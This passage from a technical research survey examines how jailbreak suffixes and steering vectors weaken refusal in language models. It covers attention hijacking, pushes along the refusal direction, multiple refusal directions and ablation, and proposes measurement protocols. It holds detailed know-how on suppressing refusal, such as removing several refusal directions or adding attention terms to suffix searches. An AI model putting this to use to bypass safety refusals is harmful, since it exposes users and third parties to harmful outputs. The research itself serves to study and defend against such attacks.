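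If a model refuses 95% of requests normally, 35% under attack and 80% after restoration, then restoration recovers 45 of the 60 percentage points lost, a share of 75%. The reset should stop at c, because pushing the projection higher can make a model refuse anything. Resetting the projections on control directions in the same way should have little effect.

Restoring the projection can overstate the role of the refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal total exceeds 5, and a harmful request normally scores 8. An attack subtracts 2 through the refusal direction and 2 by another route, leaving 4, and the model answers. Restoring the projection raises the total to 6 and the model refuses again, so the refusal direction seems to account for the whole attack, but undoing the other route would also have restored refusal. The experimenter should therefore also lower the projection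 by the same amount without the attack. Here the total would be 6 and the model would still refuse, so the change in projection was necessary for the attack but not sufficient.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness and measured how this changed the success of simple jailbreaks. When the jailbreak told the model to begin its reply with a given sentence, vectors that opposed the refusal direction more strongly helped the attack more. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on success was between −0.92 and −0.95. The sixth model, Qwen 3B, showed no clear correlation. Even the strong correlations don't establish that the vectors helped the attack by acting on refusal.

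The researchers then removed the refusal component from each vector before adding it. Averaged over three test conditions, this reduced the vectors' effect on jailbreaks by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. On Qwen 14B, for example, the average change in success under the attack just described fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The vectors should have lost nearly all their effect if the correlation reflected the whole mechanism.

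Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the missing component. The vectors most opposed to refusal may also share other features that make a model compliant. The experiment is evidence that the refusal component has a causal effect, but a much smaller one than the correlation implies.

### Effects on other abilities

Testing whether an attack changes only refusal behaviour requires harmless questions. The experimenter can ask them with and without the attack suffix and compare accuracy, fluency and refusal rate. If an attack weakens refusal in general, the model should also mistakenly refuse fewer harmless requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen models, where a vector opposing the refusal direction reduced mistaken refusals and one aligned with it increased them sharply.

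Without such tests, an attack that disrupts a model's output can be mistaken for one that removes refusal. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) split a steering vector into two parts and tested whether each could overcome refusal in Qwen2.5 7B on 50 harmful requests. The first part produced full compliance on 2% of requests and incoherent partial answers on another 40%. The second produced full compliance on 66% and partial answers on 14%. A judge that checked only for refusals would have counted the first part as successful on 42% of requests, though it had mostly made the model's output incoherent.

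The result also depends on which abilities are tested. Raj selected steering strengths that kept losses on three multiple-choice tests within a set limit. With a limit of 3 percentage points, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems still fell by 10.2 points on average, although most of the individual drops were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. A suffix that leaves multiple-choice scores intact may likewise damage longer reasoning.

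Results on refusal itself may not carry over from one format to another. When the models wrote free replies, Raj's vectors meant to reduce refusal lowered a refusal score from 2.62 without steering to 2.25, on a scale from 0 to 4. The vectors meant to increase refusal also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51.

A mirrored test can reveal that an intervention changes something broader than intended. Luo and colleagues tested vectors meant to reduce sycophancy, using 64 facts, each in one prompt where the user was wrong and one where the user was right. Across all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the vectors made the models better at contradicting wrong users, but in three of them the models also did worse when the user was right. The vectors had apparently made the models more likely to disagree in general, rather than better at correcting errors. A mirrored test for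 refusal would pair each harmful request with a harmless one that has similar wording.

### An invented example with five seeds

Suppose a gradient-free search looks for a suffix that lowers the refusal projection of an 8-billion-parameter model. Without a suffix, the model refuses 95% of the harmful test requests and correctly answers 70% of a set of harmless questions. The experimenter runs the search with five seeds and draws 19 random control directions. All these numbers are invented.

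| Seed | Standardised shift z(r̂) | Controls that fell at least as far | Refusal under attack | Refusal after restoration | Accuracy on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.6 | 0 | 30% | 85% | 69% |
| 2 | −2.2 | 0 | 40% | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 8 | 35% | 45% | 52% |
| 4 | −2.4 | 0 | 25% | 80% | 70% |
| 5 | −0.9 | 5 | 30% | 40% | 55% |

The five suffixes result in similar refusal rates, between 25% and 40%, but they lower refusal in different ways. With seeds 1, 2 and 4, the refusal projection falls further than all 19 controls, so p = 0.05 for each. Restoring it undoes 73% to 85% of the attack's effect, and accuracy hardly changes. With seeds 3 and 5, p is 0.45 and 0.30, restoration undoes only about 16% of the effect, and accuracy falls by at least 15 points. These two suffixes seem to break refusal by disrupting the model. The average shift over the five seeds, −1.74,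 doesn't describe any of them well.

The three low p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. The search selected for the refusal projection and not for the controls, which gave the refusal direction an advantage. All five tests also use the same refusal direction, so they aren't independent, and multiplying their p-values would be wrong.

The experimenter therefore runs the search five more times, each time aiming at a different control direction. These searches move their own targets by −1.5 on average, so the refusal direction is only slightly easier to move than a random one. But the model still refuses 60% of requests after them, compared with an average of 32% after the searches aimed at refusal. Aiming at an unrelated direction thus lowers refusal by 35 points, compared with 63 for the refusal direction, so more than half of the attack's effect doesn't depend on the target.

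### What to report

A study that claims an attack acts on refusal could report the following, partly adapted from the protocol of Luo and colleagues:

1. The refusal direction, layer, token positions, test requests, judge and control directions, all fixed before the attack runs.
2. The standardised shift along the refusal direction for every seed, with the shifts of all the controls and their cosines with the refusal direction.
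3. The refusal rate under random suffixes of equal length, under controls matched for disruption, and under the same search aimed at control directions.
4. The refusal rate after restoring the projection, and after lowering it by the same amount without the attack.
5. Accuracy, coherence and mistaken refusals on harmless requests with the same suffix.
6. For a negative result, evidence that the test can detect a real effect, such as its result when the experimenter removes the refusal direction itself.

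## What do token attacks do to refusal inside the model?

GCG suffixes that work on many requests tend to lower the projection onto the refusal direction, and the further they lower it, the more often they succeed. They seem to do this partly by shifting the model's attention from the request to the suffix. But refusal can depend on more than one direction, so an attack may weaken refusal without changing the projection onto the direction an experimenter measures.

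### One suffix on one model

After their removal experiments, Arditi and colleagues ran a smaller study of a token attack, using one adversarial suffix that worked on many requests in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They gave the model 128 harmful requests that it normally refused, each alone, with the suffix, and with random text of the same length. At the last position before the answer, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for the requests alone and stayed high with random text, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the suffix.

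An activation's cosine with a direction can fall while its projection onto that direction stays the same. For example, an activation of (4, 3) has a projection of 4 onto the first axis and a cosine of 0.80 with it. If a suffix changes the activation to (4, 9), the projection is still 4, but the cosine falls to 0.41.

A second measurement avoids this problem. The researchers picked the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests, and measured each head's output along that direction. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced these contributions, while random text did not. The heads normally attended mainly to the request, but with the suffix present they attended mainly to the suffix.

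A head's attention weights add up to 1, so a suffix can weaken the request's influence without changing the request. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to the request and 20% to other tokens. If a suffix scores high enough to take 80% of the total, the request's share falls to 16%, and the head passes on much less information about the request's harmfulness.

The study tested only this suffix on this model. Arditi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which adversarial suffixes hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if recognising harm and refusing depend on different directions, as the earlier study argued.

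### Which connections the suffix needs

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B. They ran GCG on each of 300 requests separately and added suffixes from intermediate steps of those runs. They then tested the suffixes on 741 harmful requests and defined a suffix's universality as the share of requests on which it succeeded. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, although GCG had optimised each for a single request, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

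To find out how the suffixes work, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention to the suffix from different groups of later positions. Almost every attack failed when they blocked it from the markers between the request and the answer, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked it from the opening words of the answer.

The suffix does more at the markers than produce an affirmative opening. When the researchers blocked the suffix's connection to the markers and forced the answer to begin with "Sure", attacks still failed almost every time. When they supplied the whole affirmative sentence, blocking the connection still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. GCG had optimised the suffixes only to produce that sentence, so this additional effect was not part of its objective.

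Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to make failed attacks succeed. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same requests, and copied the attention outputs at the markers from each successful run into the failed one. In most cases, the model then gave a harmful answer. The copied outputs contain information from the request as well as the suffix, so a weaker signal from the request may have mattered as much as a stronger one from the suffix.

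### Attention hijacking

At each layer, the attention output Y at the last marker is a sum of vectors y_i, one from each position up to that marker. Ben-Tov and colleagues define the dominance of a group of tokens T as

D(T) = (Σ_{i in T} y_i)·Y / |Y|²

The groups' dominance scores add up to 1. For example, suppose Y = (4, 0), and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0.5, −1) and the remaining tokens (0.5, 0). The suffix's dominance is 12/16 = 0.75, and the other two groups have 0.125 each.

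The researchers compared GCG suffixes with random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreak text on 30 harmful requests. In the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of text, and the request contributed much less than usual. They call this hijacking. The handwritten jailbreaks did not show it to the same degree, so telling the model to comply does not by itself explain the effect.

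More universal suffixes produced stronger hijacking. The rank correlation between universality and average dominance at layer 20 was 0.55 across 350 suffixes, and a similar 0.62 across 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The pattern held on both models among only the prompts that the model refused, so hijacking isn't just a by-product of the model being about to comply.

These correlations may partly reflect how long each search had run. Dominance rises during a GCG run, and universality probably does too, so a sample that mixes intermediate and final suffixes would show a correlation even if the final suffixes alone did not. The confidence interval for Gemma, 0.47 to 0.62, also treats suffixes from the same run as independent. Using only the final suffix of each run would avoid both problems.

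### Strengthening and weakening the hijacking

Interventions give better evidence that hijacking matters. In one experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded attention from the markers to the suffix. In another, they kept the finished attacks unchanged and modified the model. They ranked the attention contributions from the user's text to the markers by attention weight, and scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their size.

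| Model | Universality, ordinary GCG | Universality, with attention term | Attack success, unchanged model | Attack success, attention weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The success rate on the unchanged models is 60% because the researchers assembled the test prompts to give that rate. Weakening attention lowered scores by at most 1 percentage point on MMLU and 2.2 points on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. If the attack on refusal simply broke the model, it would not have been so easy to undo with such a small loss of performance. Scaling down a random 1% of the contributions would be a useful control.

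Dominance measures how much the suffix contributes to the markers, but that contribution does not have to point against the refusal direction. If the suffix displaces the request's contribution, the markers should also lose other information about the request, such as its topic, and the fall in the refusal projection would be part of this broader loss. The model could still answer the right question, because the answer positions can attend to the request directly. Comparing the refusal projection with projections onto topic directions would show how selective the loss is.

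### The push away from refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured movement along the refusal direction. For each of four models, they generated 10,000 suffixes by running GCG with 100 seeds on each of 100 harmful requests. They then tested how well each suffix worked on the 99 requests it had not been optimised for.

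For each pair of request and suffix, the change in activation is split into two parts. The suffix push is the fall in projection onto the refusal direction, and the orthogonal shift is the length of the change perpendicular to that direction. If the refusal direction is the first axis and a suffix moves the activation from (5, 2) to (2, 6), the push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

They used both numbers, along with the projection of the request without a suffix, to predict success in a logistic regression. The regression allowed for some requests being easier to attack and some suffixes being stronger in general. The coefficients give the change in the log-odds of success for an increase of one standard deviation:

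| Model | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Projection without suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.05 | 0.29 | −1.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | 3.45 | −0.78 | −4.85 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.61 | −0.28 | −1.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.06 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

With the other predictors at their averages, a coefficient of 1.06 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9, which raises a 10% chance to 24%, and a coefficient of 3.05 multiplies them by 21, which raises it to 70%. Push had the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where the request's own projection had a larger one. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, and its sign varied between models.

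Comparing weak suffixes with strong ones is a stricter test than comparing with random text, because both came from the same kind of search. The three least successful suffixes on each model barely lowered the similarity to the refusal direction, while the three most successful lowered it a lot. So GCG does not automatically produce text that suppresses refusal. Similarity in meaning between two requests explained at most 5% of the variation in how successfully a suffix carried over from one to the other.

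Among the suffixes produced from the 100 seeds per request, some failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. A researcher who tests each suffix only on its own request would record such a run as a failure, even though the suffix weakens refusal on other requests.

Ball and colleagues then tried to make GCG succeed more often by rewarding push in its loss. On Llama 3.2 1B, the best of six weights raised the share of successful pairs from 1.38% to 2.14%, but two of the other weights lowered it. Rewarding the orthogonal shift instead raised the share from 1.45% to 2.65%, or from only 29 to 53 successes out of 2,000 pairs. Picking the best of six weights inflates both gains.

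These experiments are therefore much weaker evidence than the regressions that the refusal direction plays a special role. Rewarding movement at right angles to it seemed to help at least as much, though those suffixes may also have had a larger push. Among reworded versions of the requests, those with a higher refusal projection were harder to attack, but the correlation was also weak, at −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

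### Do different kinds of attack share a mechanism?

Other attacks may work differently from GCG suffixes. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests on five models. They trained probes on the activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether an attack would succeed. The probes were right 70% to 89% of the time on new examples of the attacks they had been trained on.

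The probes did much worse on attacks left out of their training data. On four of the five models, average accuracy was below 70%, and for many attacks it was below the 50% expected from guessing. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but add that there could be a universal feature their probes can't detect.

A simpler explanation for accuracy below 50% may be that the feature transfers to the new attack but the probe's threshold doesn't. Suppose a probe predicts success whenever a score exceeds 2. On a new attack, failures score between 3 and 4 and successes between 5 and 6. The score separates them perfectly, but the probe predicts success every time, so its accuracy equals the attack's success rate, say 30%. A measure that depends only on the ranking of the scores would distinguish the two explanations.

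The attacks in this collection were also mostly role-play, templates and encodings such as Base64. GCG is listed for Gemma 7B but not for the other four models. A difference between how an encoded request and a fictional persona affect a model would not be surprising, and it would be little evidence of whether two GCG suffixes also differ in their effects.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to alter activations, pushing them towards predicted attack success. Average compliance with harmful requests rose from 21.0% to 27.8% with a linear probe, which moves activations along one direction, and to 41.0% with a small neural network as the probe. Each average is uncertain by about 6 points, but the results suggest that one fixed direction misses part of what makes attacks succeed.

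### One refusal direction or many?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for further directions that cause refusal when added and, when removed, end refusal without changing the model's answers to harmless requests. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five such directions at right angles to one another. Mixtures of these directions with positive weights, which together form a cone, mostly worked too.

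Orthogonal directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. When the researchers removed a direction orthogonal to the difference of means r, the activations' similarity to r also fell in later layers. They therefore searched for directions whose removal leaves the similarity to r unchanged at every layer, and whose own similarity to the activations is unchanged when r is removed, and they found several. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together ended refusal more often than removing r.

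They then used GCG to find suffixes that lower the similarity to the first of these independent directions while making an affirmative answer more likely. The suffixes lowered the similarity considerably and succeeded on 36% of requests, about as often as removing the direction itself. Text can therefore reach a refusal direction other than r. These suffixes may also have lowered the similarity to r, because the same suffix can affect two directions that are independent under removal, and the affirmative target may have contributed.

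Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, looked for several refusal directions instead of one. They divided the activations on harmful prompts into 16 regions and subtracted the average harmless activation from the centre of each. Many of the resulting directions were close to r and to one another. With the best combination of two to seven directions removed, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 88% of requests, compared with 15% with a single direction removed. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 59% and 0%.

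The gap is probably smaller than it looks from these figures. For the larger sets, Piras and colleagues tried up to 512 combinations on validation prompts, which gave their method more chances to find an effective one. Their single direction also did unusually badly. They could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had reported for Llama 2 7B on the same test set.

Refusals also differ in their reasons. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Adding any of the directions made the model refuse, though the wording of the refusals differed. Removing them had much less uniform effects. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that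 the model stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a single category | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| From all eleven categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The directions have similar effects when added partly because refusal rates are already near their maximum. At the strength shown for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues report the same overall trade-off at lower strengths, though refusal rose somewhat more slowly for the categories unrelated to safety. They also broke the directions down into smaller learned features and found a core set that the categories share, plus others specific to certain topics or styles of refusal.

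Directions can be interchangeable when added but not when removed. For example, suppose a model refuses whenever a + b exceeds 5, where a and b are coordinates along two perpendicular directions. A typical harmless request is at (1, 1) and a typical harmful one is at (6, 6). Adding 5 to either coordinate of the harmless request gives a total of 7, so the model refuses. Setting a to zero for the harmful request leaves a total of 6, so the model still refuses. The difference between the harmful and harmless means is (5, 5), and removing that direction from the harmful request brings the total to zero, so the model no longer refuses.

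In this example, several directions can trigger refusal, but the model decides by a single sum. If the threshold were 8 instead of 5, removing either coordinate would end refusal, and so would removing any direction between them. A cone of refusal directions can therefore exist in a model that has only one way of refusing. Stronger evidence against the one-direction account would be that removing several directions works better than removing the best single one, given an equally thorough search for both.

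### Testing a subspace

A specificity test depends less on the number of directions than on whether r covers all of them. In the example, let r be the direction of a, which could happen if a researcher computed r from one category of request. A suffix that moves a harmful request from (6, 6) to (6, −2) lowers the total to 4, and the model answers. The projection onto r hasn't changed, so restoring it would do nothing, and a researcher who tested only r would wrongly conclude that the attack had bypassed refusal.

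The experimenter can instead choose k refusal-related directions before the attack and convert them into unit vectors q₁, …, q_k at right angles to one another. These span a subspace. The test then records each projection h·q_j with and without the suffix, and the restoration edit becomes

h′ = h + Σ_j (c_j − h·q_j) q_j

where c_j is the projection for the same request without the attack. The separate projections are more informative than the total length within the subspace. If a projection changes from 4 to −4, the length stays the same, but the effect on refusal may reverse.

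Making the vectors orthogonal matters because Piras and colleagues and Joad and colleagues found directions that overlap, and removing overlapping directions one at a time can undo part of the previous edit. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (2, 1). Removing the first direction leaves (0, 1). Removing the second from that leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a component along the first.

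A larger subspace makes the test easier to pass. If the subspace had as many dimensions as the activation, the edit would restore the whole activation and undo almost any attack, whatever its mechanism. Control subspaces therefore need the same number of dimensions as the refusal subspace. Suppose restoring r recovers 20% of the lost refusals, restoring a five-dimensional refusal subspace recovers 80%, and restoring comparable five-dimensional control subspaces recovers 15%. The attack would then act mainly on parts of refusal that r does not capture. If the control subspaces recovered 70%, the result would provide little evidence about refusal.

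### Suffixes found without gradients

All the suffixes that Ben-Tov, Ball, Wollschläger and their colleagues studied came from GCG. None of these studies measured suffixes from a gradient-free search in the same way, so we can't tell from them whether such suffixes are less specific than GCG's.

Piras and colleagues included the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, but compared only success rates. On Llama 3 8B, the random search succeeded on 91.2% of requests and GCG on 1.9%. The random search's handwritten template may account for much of the difference, so measuring the search's own effect on refusal would require also running the template without the optimised suffix.

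Dominance and suffix push each take one forward pass per prompt to measure, with no generated answer, so a researcher could apply them to finished suffixes from any search. The cleanest comparison would be between ordinary GCG and GCG with random proposals. If gradient-free attacks are less specific, their successful suffixes should show less push for the same orthogonal shift, both along r and within a wider refusal subspace. Similar values for the two searches would count against the hypothesis.
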